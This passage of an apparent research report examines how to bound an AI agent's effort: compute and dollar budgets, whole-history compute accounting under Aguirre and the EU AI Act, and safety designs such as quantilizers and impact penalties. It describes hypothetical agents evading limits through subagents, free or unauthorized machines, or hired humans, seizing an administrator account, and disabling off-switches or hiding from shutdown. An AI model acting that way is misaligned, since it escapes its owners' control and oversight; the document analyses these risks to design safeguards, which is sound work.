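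Suppose a network split cuts off two groups of agents from each other while one unit of their budget is still unassigned. Neither group can tell whether the other has already used the unit. A rule that lets both groups use it while cut off will sometimes let them use two units in total, so the owner must either assign the unit in advance or make at least one group wait. Assigning the whole budget in advance keeps the work going but may leave tokens with a group that doesn't need them.

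Zhu and Wang proved these guarantees mathematically for the protocol and supported the proofs with exhaustive checks of small cases and experiments in which they deliberately crashed two cooperating processes. They did not test the protocol in a working business or with commercial models. The proofs assume that each action has a known maximum charge and that every protected action passes through the gateway. The protocol doesn't calculate prices, so someone else has to decide what to charge for a search or a solver run.

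### Putting tokens and tools on one bill

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, use money as the common unit. For an agent that searches the web, they define the total cost of answering a question as

total cost = token cost + (number of searches × price of a search) + (number of pages opened × price of opening a page)

The token cost follows the model provider's price list, which has separate rates for text the model reads, text it writes, and text it has already read and can reuse at a lower price. The researchers charge a flat $0.001 for each call to either tool, an average based on providers' prices and their own runs.

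The formula measures cost after the run. During the run, the agent has a limited number of calls to each tool, and a small add-on called Budget Tracker shows it how many remain after each tool response. On a set of difficult search questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro without the tracker answered 12.6% correctly with a limit of 100 calls per tool, at an average cost of 9.9 cents. With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool, it answered 12.8% correctly at a cost of 6.8 cents, or 31.3% less.

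Tool calls make up a small part of these bills. The agent without the tracker made 15.6 calls on average, which cost about 1.6 of its 9.9 cents. If each call cost ten times as much, the totals would be roughly 24 cents without the tracker and 15 cents with it. The agent with the tracker would still be cheaper because it uses fewer tokens and makes fewer calls. In other comparisons, the assumed price per call can change which agent is cheaper. An agent that spends 10 cents on tokens and makes 5 calls costs 10.5 cents at the flat rate, while one that spends 5 cents on tokens and makes 40 calls costs 9 cents. At ten times the price per call, the first costs 15 cents and the second 45 cents.

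### What a price leaves out

A search engine charges the same price for a query whether it answers from a stored list or uses a thousand machines. Its reply doesn't show which it did, so the agent's owner has to guess how much computation the query used.

Model providers can also vary the computation behind a given price. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that a provider may route a request to a cheaper model without the user being able to tell. They argue that payment per token can reward wordiness, while a subscription can reward the provider for settling for lower quality. If the larger model in the timetable example cost $4 for 400,000 tokens, and the provider substituted one with a tenth of the active parameters, the school would still pay $4 but get a tenth of the arithmetic. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen would prefer that users pay for results, such as a fixed fee for each suitable job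 candidate an agent finds. This may give providers better incentives, but it would make the price an even poorer guide to computation, because a provider could earn the same fee with one model call or ten thousand.

Cheap resources cause a bigger problem for a dollar budget than opaque ones. The solver's run costs about $15, which is over the school's $5 limit. With a 75% discount for schools, it would cost $3.84, and the agent could go ahead. With free trial credits, it would cost nothing, and the agent could repeat it every night. The same is true if the agent uses a machine without permission, except that the machine's owner pays. The solver does the same work in all these cases. Dividing the budget carefully among subagents doesn't help, because even the smallest share covers a price of zero.

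A dollar limit may even push an agent toward free computation, since only that leaves its budget unchanged. This is fine if the owner only wants to control the bill and the resources aren't stolen, but it defeats the purpose if the owner wants to limit the agent's effort or abilities.

One response is to charge the agent a standard rate, whatever the school pays. At 4 cents per core-hour, a solver run on free credits would count as $15 and exceed the limit. This works only for machines whose use the school can measure, including its own, so it doesn't cover an outside service that doesn't report how much the agent used or a machine that nobody knows the agent is using.

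The list of permitted tools in Ye and Tan's contracts provides a second safeguard. If it includes only services that report their use, a conserved budget can cover everything the agent delegates to them. But the agent then can't use any other services, which for now would rule out most of the web.

Even with perfect reporting, the agent is charged only for work that starts because it asked. The deputy head finished last year's timetable before the school gave the agent its task, so that work didn't come out of any allowance. The agent can reuse those weeks of work and be charged only for the few tokens it takes to read the file.

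## Counting everything that went into a result

To count the computation behind last year's timetable as the agent's, the school would need a rule that includes work done before the task began. The widest accounting boundary does this by counting all the computation that contributed to a result, no matter who did it, where or when.

### The compute causal graph

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the most complete rule for counting the computation that went into a result. Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent the development of superhuman AI, partly by limiting the computation behind any AI system's output. Such a limit requires a rule for what to count, which the appendixes give in four definitions.

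The compute causal graph of an output is the set of digital computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. It includes the computation used to produce the answer, prepare the input, collect the data and train the model. If another AI model generated some of the data, the graph also includes the computation behind that data, and so on backwards. If it is unclear whether an earlier computation mattered, the accountant should assume it did. The count stops wherever a human has significantly changed the input.

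The other three definitions build on this one. Training compute is the total computation in the causal graph of a trained model. Output compute is the total in the causal graph of one output, including the training compute of every model that contributed to it. The inference compute rate (inference means running a trained model) is the speed at which output compute grows. If O₁ and O₂ are the output compute of two successive outputs, and t is the time between them, then

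inference compute rate = (O₂ − O₁) / t

For a model that answers questions steadily, this is roughly the speed of the machines it runs on.

Suppose a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model on text that people wrote. It then uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP to prepare medical data and 10²³ FLOP to train the model further on that data. The medical model's training compute is 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Next, the company uses 10²⁴ FLOP to distil it into a smaller model, which learns from the larger one's output. The small model's training compute is 1.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because it includes all the compute that went into the larger model. If the company trained five versions of the small model and its staff chose the best, the four rejected versions would not count, because Aguirre leaves out trials that people discard on their own judgement.

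In the timetable example, this rule would count the solver's 384 core-hours, the larger model's 400,000 tokens and the training of both language models. It would not count the deputy head's weeks of work, because the graph contains only digital computations. If the deputy head had used a solver last year and the agent copied the resulting schedule, that solver run would also count, unless the deputy head had rearranged most of the solver's schedule by hand.

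### Work done earlier or elsewhere

The main argument for this wide boundary is that an agent can't avoid it by moving work elsewhere. A budget for delegated work misses a solver run from the night before, because the agent only reads the saved file. With a causal graph, that run counts because a different schedule in the file would have led to a different timetable. It would still count if it had used free trial credits or somebody else's machine, since neither the price nor the owner affects whether a computation could have changed the result.

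This matters because stored work can replace much later work. *A Cryptanalytic Time–Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) gives a classic example. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key. Suppose there are 2⁶⁰ possible keys, about 10¹⁸, and an attacker who knows that every message starts with the same block of text sees the scrambled block and wants the key. Trying every key at a billion per second would take about 37 years. With a list of the scrambled block for every key, the attacker could look up the key at once, but the list would need 2⁶⁰ entries.

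Hellman's method needs far less storage than the full list and far less time than the full search. The attacker prepares as follows.

1. Choose a starting key, scramble the known block with it, and turn the result into a new key by a fixed rule. Repeat this 2²⁰ times (about a million) to get a chain of keys.
2. Store only the first and last keys of the chain.
3. Make 2²⁰ such chains to form a table, then make 2²⁰ tables, each with a different rule for turning results into keys.

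The preparation takes 2²⁰ × 2²⁰ × 2²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ steps, as many as trying every key. It leaves 2²⁰ × 2²⁰ = 2⁴⁰ stored entries. At 16 bytes each, they take up about 18 terabytes, which fits on one or two hard disks.

When a scrambled block arrives, the attacker turns it into a key with the first table's rule and continues the chain from there, checking after each step whether the key is one of the stored last keys. If it is, the attacker goes back to the first key of that chain and runs forward to find the secret key just before the scrambled block. Going through all the tables takes about 2²⁰ × 2²⁰ = 2⁴⁰ steps, or 18 minutes at a billion steps per second. (The method misses some keys because chains can run into each other.) More generally, for N keys, M stored entries and T steps per search,

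T × M² = N²

so doubling the storage cuts the search time to a quarter.

Counting only from when the scrambled block arrives would give 2⁴⁰ steps, less than a millionth of the work that produced the answer. Anyone who copies the disk can also find keys in 18 minutes without doing the long search.

Language models can prepare in a similar way. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had a model read the background to a problem before anyone asked a question about it, and write down conclusions that might be useful. On two sets of mathematics problems, this preparation cut the computation needed at question time to about a fifth for the same accuracy. When ten related questions shared a background, the average weighted token count per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. The weighting counted each token at question time as ten earlier ones, because speed matters more once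 a user is waiting.

Without that weighting, the saving depends more heavily on how many questions follow. Suppose a model needs 1,000 tokens per question without preparation, but only 200 after spending 5,000 tokens on preparation. Preparing reduces the total for ten questions from 10,000 tokens to 7,000, but increases the total for three questions from 3,000 to 5,600. Counting only the tokens used to answer the questions would show a saving of 80% in both cases.

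Researchers often leave preparation out of their computation counts. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes a controller that decides how many attempts or revisions to make on each problem. To build it, the researchers generated the full range of attempts, up to 48 per problem in one setting. They exclude this work from the computation per problem and estimate it separately. Separating the two is reasonable because the preparation happens once, but two methods with the same computation per problem may have needed very different amounts of preparation.

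The trained model is the largest store of earlier work that most agents use. Its parameters are the saved result of months of computation, and an agent can download a finished model in minutes, as some agents on a limited budget have done.

### How much of the training to charge

Suppose a model whose training took 10²⁶ FLOP answers a question with 10¹⁵. If we charge the answer with all of the training, its total is

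10²⁶ + 10¹⁵ ≈ 10²⁶

We could instead amortise the training, which means spreading its cost over all the model's later uses. If the model answers 10¹² questions before its owner retires it, the total for each answer is

10²⁶ / 10¹² + 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁴ + 10¹⁵ = 1.1 × 10¹⁵

The two totals for the same answer differ by a factor of about 90 billion. The amortised total depends heavily on the assumed number of questions.

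| Questions the training is spread over | Share of training per answer (FLOP) | Total per answer (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁶ | About 10²⁶ |
| 10⁹ | 10¹⁷ | 1.01 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10¹² | 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| No training charged | 0 | 10¹⁵ |

Nobody knows which row is right while the model is still in use, but we can make a rough estimate from how developers divide their computation between training and inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about 1 to 4. At that ratio, the model would answer 4 × 10¹¹ questions, and each answer would account for 1.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in total.

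Amortisation is also easy to manipulate. If a model has answered a billion questions, its owner can have it answer nine billion trivial ones and cut the training share of every answer to a tenth. The more basic problem is that amortisation, though suited to dividing a bill, hides most of the work that makes a system capable. Each answer uses all the training, however many other answers do the same, just as each search with Hellman's tables benefits from all 2⁶⁰ steps.

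Aguirre wants to limit capability and therefore counts all the computation used in training. The proposed cap on the total computation behind any output starts at 10²⁷ FLOP. The total makes sense for limiting a system's capability, but it is nearly useless for limiting a single task. If the model in the example uses a thousand times as much computation on a question, 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 10¹⁵, its total rises by one part in a hundred million. Training makes up so much of the total that neither the agent nor its owner can change it much during a task.

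Aguirre's second cap limits the rate of inference compute to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The two caps interact if an agent keeps building on its own earlier outputs, because all the computation behind those outputs stays in the graph and counts toward the first cap. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has 9 × 10²⁶ left under that cap. At the highest permitted rate, it would use this up in 9 million seconds, or about 104 days, unless a human significantly changed its input in the meantime.

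Another way to combine past and present work is a weighted sum of their logarithms, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests as a simple, imperfect measure of capability. With a weight of one half for each, the model in the example would score (26 + 15)/2 = 20.5. A model with only 10²⁴ FLOP of training that spent 10¹⁷ on the question would get the same score. In a plain sum, the first model's total would be about a hundred times the second's, because the work on the question is a negligible part of both totals. The logarithmic score reflects that developers can replace some training with more work per question. However, somebody has to choose the weights, and the right ones may differ between chess, chemistry and timetabling.

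### Rules for counting the work behind a model

So far, lawmakers have had to decide only what counts toward training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act, the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a US executive order that is no longer in force, and the UK's emerging non-statutory code. None of them sets a limit or a duty based on the computation a model uses after training. Although these rules cover building models rather than running agents, they deal with the same questions about stored and discarded work.

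For a simple model, the count is easy. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is just below the European threshold. The developer can check this against the hardware. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 26 days. The difficulty is deciding which other computations to add.

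Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles for this accounting. They apply to money as well as computation, and several close loopholes.

| Principle | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Count all the work that goes into developing the model | A developer could report only the final training run and omit earlier stages |
| Leave out the work behind open resources that already existed | Nobody can reconstruct all the work behind public data and free software |
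| Leave out work that reduces risks | Developers would otherwise have a reason to do less safety testing |
| Accept reasonable estimates | Exact figures may be impossible to obtain |
| Require itemised reports | A single total hides what the developer included |
| Set independent thresholds for cost and computation | A project can be small by one measure and large by the other |
| Update the thresholds and standards regularly | Better methods achieve the same results with less computation |

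Casper and co-authors mainly criticize industry guidelines that count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches and repeated calculations. A developer who follows such guidelines could train a model in several stages, abandon some of them, and leave much of the work out of the report. The three researchers also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, because otherwise two companies could each train half a model and stay below the threshold.

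The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how to count computation toward the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses systemic risk, which brings additional duties. The Commission had not revised the guidelines by May 2026. They are not legally binding, but according to the Commission's summary, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they guide enforcement, which has included fines since August 2026.

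The European Commission generally asks developers to count all computation that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of artificial training data and uses the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer had to produce them all to find those 10. If a developer combines existing models by merging their parameters, the computation used to train each one counts. Estimates should be accurate to within 30%.

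However, the exceptions to the general rule are broad, and several depart from Aguirre's definitions.

| Computation | Aguirre | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Training the larger model that a distilled model learns from | Counts | Does not count |
| Generating private training data, including samples that software rejects | Counts | Counts |
| Generating AI-written data that is publicly accessible | Counts, unless a human has significantly changed the data | Does not count |
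| Training a separate model that scores the main model's answers | Counts | Does not count |
| Failed experiments from which only people learn | Does not count | Does not count |

The exception for distillation makes the largest difference. Suppose a larger model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, then used 10²⁴ FLOP to generate private training data, and a small model used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to learn from that data. The small model's training compute is 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Aguirre's definition but 6 × 10²⁴ by the Commission's, which is below the threshold. The 30% margin hardly matters next to this nearly 18-fold difference. *Model Distillation*, a guide from the UK government, notes that distilled models typically use 80% to 95% less computation than large frontier models. The Commission's rule also treats the small model as needing little compute to build, although the model may owe much of its ability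 to the larger one.

A practical reason for the exception is that a developer who learns from another company's model often can't know how much computation went into it. But the exception applies even when the same developer trained both models.

Taken literally, the exception for public data would let a developer publish its own artificial data and then train on it without counting the work of generating it. Casper and co-authors' second principle would close this gap by exempting only open resources that already existed. An owner could adopt a similar rule for agents. If an agent used a free solver program published before the task, only its running time would count, but the work of preparing a schedule that the agent had posted online the previous night would still count.

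### Where the count could end

One objection to the causal graph is that it has no natural end. The agent's output depends on its model, which depends on its training data, which may include web pages that thousands of other models helped to write. The output also depends on the software that sorted those pages, the programs that compiled that software, and the computers on which engineers designed the chips. Because the definition sets no minimum contribution, one AI-written paragraph in the training data could require counting the whole training of the model that wrote it.

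A long chain of earlier models is not a problem in itself. Suppose each model learned from one predecessor whose training took a tenth as much computation. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, the total is

10²⁶ × (1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + …) ≈ 1.11 × 10²⁶

so all the predecessors together add only 11%. The count gets out of hand when a model has many predecessors of its own size. If the training data includes text from twenty other models that each took 10²⁶ FLOP, the total is 2.1 × 10²⁷, more than twice Aguirre's cap, even if each of the twenty contributed a single page.

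The available replies all stop the count at some chosen point. Aguirre stops where a human has significantly changed the input. Casper and co-authors stop at open resources that already existed, and the European Commission stops at public data, partly because developers may be unable to tell artificial data from the rest. A regulator could also set a fixed date, leaving out the computation behind any text that provably existed before, say, September 2021, and counting all computation since then. A date is harder to dispute than whether a change was significant, but the amount of later work to trace would grow every year while the body of exempt text stayed the same.

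These stopping points are conventions and don't follow from the idea of counting everything. Financial accounting has similar conventions. A firm records what it paid for a machine and doesn't trace the cost of the mine that supplied the steel. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes this comparison in calling for shared standards for computation. Conventions can work well if everyone uses the same ones, but they weaken the claim that moving work elsewhere doesn't keep it from being counted, since an agent or developer can move it just beyond the stopping point.

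### Who could check the count

Outsiders also can't observe most of the graph. The school can measure the computation on its own machines, but it can't find out how much went into training the larger model, and the company that trained the model may not want to reveal it.

Existing records can set an upper limit on computation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that no single job a customer ran on a cloud provider's machines can have used more computation than the provider sold that customer in total. A customer who has bought 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP can't have trained a 10²⁵ FLOP model on that provider's machines alone, though the customer might have used several providers.

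More detailed records would need special hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing a secure processor beside each AI chip to attach to every intermediate result a receipt recording how much computation went into it. The next processor adds its own computation to the total and passes the receipt on. In principle, an inspector could then trace a finished model back to the random numbers it started from and add up all the computation in between.

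Simple addition would count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 1,000 operations and sends its result to chips B and C, which do 100 each and send their results to chip D. The receipts from B and C would both show 1,100, so D would record 2,200, although the true total is 1,200. Keeping the entire graph of which computations fed into which would prevent this, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that the record for 100,000 chips would grow by a gigabyte every second. It proposes that each device instead keep a running tally for every chip that could have influenced its data. When two receipts list the same chip, D keeps the larger number instead of adding them, so its tally would show 1,000 for A, 100 for B and 100 for C, which add up to 1,200.

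An inspector may also be able to rule out a violation without identifying every job the chips ran. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that training and other AI jobs look alike at the level of a single chip, since both consist of basic arithmetic. A data centre's operator can instead account for most of what the chips did and show that the rest was too little for a violation. If the chips could have performed 10²⁶ operations in a year and the operator can account for 97% of them, at most 3 × 10²⁴ remain, too few to train a model that requires 10²⁵ operations.

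Aguirre would phase in the reporting, starting with quarterly good-faith estimates and ending with a cryptographically certified total attached to each output. The school could then read the larger model's total from its reply. That total would still omit work done on computers without the special hardware, probably including the one that runs the solver, and any work done before the system began.

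It may also fail when somebody wants to hide where a model's abilities came from. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes developers who covertly collect the outputs of another company's model and train their own model on them. If such a developer saves the outputs as ordinary text without their receipts, the link to the original model is lost. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control computation after training and found none adequate against a technically strong state that runs the model itself.

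### A person in the middle

The human cut-off keeps the count finite, but developers can also use it to lower the count. Suppose a company trains 100 models with 10²⁵ FLOP each, or 10²⁷ in all. If a program picks the best one, all 100 belong in the causal graph, because a different result from any of them could have changed the choice. If an employee looks at the same scores and picks the same model, Aguirre's rule leaves out the other 99 and the total falls to 10²⁵, even though the employee's choice among 100 options contributed less than seven bits of information.

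An agent could do the same on a smaller scale. It could pay someone $4 to rearrange the solver's finished schedule a little, and if the changes were significant enough, the solver's 384 core-hours would no longer count. The cut-off can also be used to test whether a result is the agent's work or the person's, but an agent could abuse it by hiring the person who makes the change.

Casper and co-authors' approach would remove part of the incentive, since developers would have to count discarded branches no matter who discarded them. However, a developer who honestly tries many ideas would get a higher total than one whose first idea happens to work. For other human contributions, the burden of proof could lie with whoever wants to stop the count. Aguirre already requires a clear reason for treating an earlier computation as irrelevant, and a regulator could ask for an equally clear reason before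 accepting that a person's change was significant.

The European Commission's exception for failed experiments has a similar weakness, but it may come to cover less even if its text stays the same. It covers computation that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". When AI agents run the experiments, draw the lessons and write the next training program, no human learns the lessons, so on a literal reading the computation counts.

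Even a complete record of this kind would count only what went into producing the output. The total for the agent's draft timetable would be the same whether the teachers ignored the draft or spent the next month swapping lessons because of it.

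## Limiting what the agent brings about

The school could limit what the agent does to the world, or how hard it pushes the world toward its goal, instead of counting what goes into a task. The number of tokens or core-hours used to make the timetable would not matter, as long as the agent produced one and changed little else. The main argument for this approach is that an agent able to build other agents can keep within almost any limit on inputs and still start an unlimited amount of work.

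### The subagent problem

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the difficulty in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015). Suppose a designer tells an AI to achieve a goal within a certain number of computer cycles. If the AI can create a subagent within that limit, it can comply while the subagent pursues the same goal without the restriction. The same applies to a cap on energy or negentropy (roughly, usable energy). A powerful subagent would help with almost any goal, so Armstrong expects many different restrictions to fail this way. Switching off the original AI achieves little once the subagent exists, and even an AI whose goal is to shut itself down has no reason to shut down its subagents.

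A conserved budget covers only the subagents that an agent starts through its own harness. To cover others, a designer would need to define "subagent", which Armstrong considers almost impossible. The definition would have to settle whether subagents include a company, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that run on different computers and occasionally communicate. Armstrong's best candidate is a reactive intelligence with planning abilities, but an AI could get around that definition by building something that doesn't react in the specified way. For example, a solver that tries every timetable in a fixed order reacts to very little but can still do the whole job.

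One commenter objected that humans are powerful minds that can't build subagents, so a designer might be able to keep an AI from building them too. Others replied that humans would be much better at building subagents if they could copy their brains, and that a world with one AI also has plenty of tools for making more. These replies look stronger now that many agents can start a copy of themselves with one command.

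Armstrong finds it more promising to limit influence. A rule that keeps the AI from having much influence by any route also limits what it can do through subagents, without having to define a subagent. But the subagents may still exist, ready to exploit any gap in the definition of influence.

### Satisficers that build maximizers

A satisficer, which accepts any good enough plan, might seem unlikely to build anything so powerful. Armstrong's earlier post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives a reason to doubt this. If U is the agent's utility and E stands for the expected value, then

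E[U | some agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U | some agent satisfices U]

because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes makes another. (An exception is a world where others punish maximizers.) Suppose the satisficer has a plan that meets its threshold. If it built a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out the plan, that would meet the threshold too. When the plan is complicated and the maximizer is simple to build, building it is the easier way to reach the threshold.

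This only makes the maximizer acceptable. Whether a satisficer would choose it depends on how it picks among acceptable plans, which the definition leaves open. A commenter on the post described a game show in which a satisficer can reach its threshold of 9 expected paperclips only by turning itself into a maximizer before a coin toss. A contestant who loses the toss gets 8 paperclips. A contestant who wins is offered 9, but gets 10 by refusing them. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it can expect only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximizer would refuse them, so it can expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

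Another commenter pointed out that an agent that chooses a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong concluded that such an agent would already behave like a maximizer in many situations.

The argument also depends on a particular definition of satisficing. Armstrong's agent settles for 9 paperclips even though it values 10 more highly, so a maximizer could still improve the outcome by the agent's own standards. One commenter proposed building satisfaction into the utility function, for example by setting utility to 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. This agent has a reason not to build a paperclip maximizer, which would overshoot that range. Armstrong replied that the agent was now a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that they differed only on how to use the word "satisficing".

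The new definition escapes the 2011 argument, but it doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. If the utility depends on the actual number of paperclips, the agent can always make itself a little surer of the number, as the broomstick did with its buckets. If it depends on the expected number, as in the commenter's formula, all plans whose expected number falls within the range are equally good, including building a powerful machine that makes exactly ten paperclips and guards them forever.

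### Charging for optimization

Arbital's *Mild optimization* notes that a sufficiently advanced human intelligence at some point "gets lazy" and builds an AI because that is less work than doing the job. A limit on an AI's own effort would let it do the same. Arbital therefore requires that a second AI doing hard optimization count against the first, however little effort it took to build. If the second AI is mild to the same degree as the first, building it could count as mild. Arbital would also count the power of any other optimizing processes that the AI deliberately creates, inside itself or in its surroundings, even if they are easy to create.

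A satisficer doesn't meet this requirement, because it would accept other ways of choosing as readily as its present one. At many steps of its reasoning, and when it builds something small such as a thermostat, taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one.

Arbital doesn't give a formula for the amount of optimization. One natural candidate is how high the actual result ranks among the possible results. If it is in the best fraction q, the amount is log₂(1/q) bits. A timetable that is the best of 10 million random ones represents about 23 bits. Unlike a token count, this number is the same whether the agent, a larger model or a solver found the timetable, no matter how efficiently. But the number changes with the set of timetables used for comparison. The same timetable might be only the best of 20 that a deputy head might draw up, or about 4 bits.

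### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that limits optimization in this sense. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) illustrates the need for it with an AI that maximizes its stock-market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a list of actions with probabilities, such as those a competent person might take in the same position. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to the original probabilities.

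The following invented figures show what a quantilizer with q = 10% would do about the timetable.

| Action | Expected utility | Share of ordinary actions | Chance that the quantilizer picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an unrestricted maximizer and give it the job | 0.9999 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Run a solver for an hour and check the result | 0.98 | 4% | 40% |
| Correct last year's timetable carefully | 0.95 | 16% | About 60% |
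| Correct last year's timetable in a hurry | 0.70 | About 80% | 0% |

A maximizer would certainly take the first action, and a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 could take any of the first three. The quantilizer takes the first with a probability of one in 100,000. Raising the first action's utility further wouldn't change this, because the action is already in the top 10% and its rarity does the rest. In general, if P(a) is the ordinary probability of an action, the quantilizer picks it with a probability of at most

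P(a) / q

This is why quantilizers don't favour building a stronger optimizer. Arbital describes this as the design's key idea, because a satisficer may accept a maximizer as readily as any other solution.

The same bound applies to harms that nobody thought to include in the utility function. If ordinary ways of making a timetable cause $2 of unnoticed harm on average, a 10% quantilizer causes at most $20 on average, and a 0.1% quantilizer at most $2,000. The guarantee requires only that the ordinary actions be safe on average, but it weakens as the quantilizer becomes more selective. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the related criticism that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful.

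According to the post, quantilizing also takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. To pick from the best thousandth of plans by sampling, an agent has to generate about 1,000 candidates. At 2,000 tokens each, that is 2 million tokens, or 20 times the school's allowance. An agent that optimizes mildly can therefore still use a lot of computation.

The bound also loosens over a series of decisions. If an agent quantilizes ten steps separately at 10%, a sequence of steps can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. A sequence that would ordinarily occur once in a trillion tries could have a 1% chance of occurring. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but the agent then has to generate and compare them.

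For current agents, the greatest difficulty may be choosing the base distribution. If it comes from the logs of agents that routinely start subagents, starting one won't be rare in that distribution. Suppose that starting an unrestricted subagent accounts for 5% of the logged actions, and that these actions score highest. A 10% quantilizer would choose one of them half the time, and a 5% quantilizer would always choose one. Writers at Forethought, a research organisation, also told a reader of their newsletter that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

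### Penalizing changes to the world

An impact measure puts the limit on the agent's effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the AI's utility as

U = u − μR

where u is the utility from its task, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty matters. They keep u bounded, so that no success at the task can justify an unlimited penalty. They compare the world in which the AI is on with the world in which a chance fault kept it from ever switching on.

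Everything the AI does changes the future a little, if only by moving some atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world only by a very large number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for a complete set of values for these quantities, one version of the penalty is

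R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|

They hope that with billions of quantities, an AI could not become very powerful without disturbing some of them. A subagent's effects don't need to be counted separately, because they are already part of the difference between the two worlds.

Finding a safe value of μ is hard. A cautious designer would start with μ high enough that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the first setting at which the AI acts may already be dangerous. There may be no safe setting if people can tell that the AI has acted, because that knowledge alone could affect economic policy or later AI development. They also note that several low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. Copying an impact allowance may therefore cause the same kind of problem as copying a token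 budget.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by what the agent becomes able or unable to do. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the agent has a main goal and a set of auxiliary goals. It doesn't pursue the auxiliary goals, but it pays a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue them. For action a in situation s, the penalty is

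PENALTY(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and n is the number of auxiliary goals. Q₁(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on the first auxiliary goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could, with later rewards counting for less. The vertical bars mean that gains and losses of ability both add to the penalty.

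The units of these rewards are arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scale. If all the auxiliary rewards are positive, the scale can be the agent's total ability when it does nothing:

SCALE(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the reward for its main goal and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose λ is 1 and the school's agent has three auxiliary goals, with values of 10, 10 and 20 if it does nothing. Posting a draft timetable would change the values to 10, 9 and 20. Taking over the school's administrator account would produce a slightly better timetable but change the values to 15, 16 and 35, because the account would help with almost any goal.

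| Action | Reward | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post a draft | 0.9 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| Take over the account | 1 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The agent posts the draft. Nobody had to list the takeover as forbidden or count the tokens it would have used.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals, as well as losses, because of cases like shutdown. If an agent expects its operators to switch it off, hiding from them leaves it better able to achieve every goal than doing nothing would. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding.

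They tested the method in five gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. The agent had to avoid side effects such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person, or disabling its own off-switch. With 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and a perfect model of each world, it got the best outcome in all five. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent failed three of them. As few as five random auxiliary goals produced careful behaviour, which supports the idea that being able to achieve one goal often goes with being able to achieve others.

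A version without the model disabled its off-switch because Q₁(s, ∅) covers only one step of doing nothing, after which the agent does its best. An agent that did nothing now could still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it now seemed to change little. In the paper's simplified calculation, the penalty is 1 when it should be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. At the paper's setting of γ = 0.996, the penalty should be 250. The planning version avoids the error by comparing the two situations after several steps of inaction.

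### The robot and the teleporters

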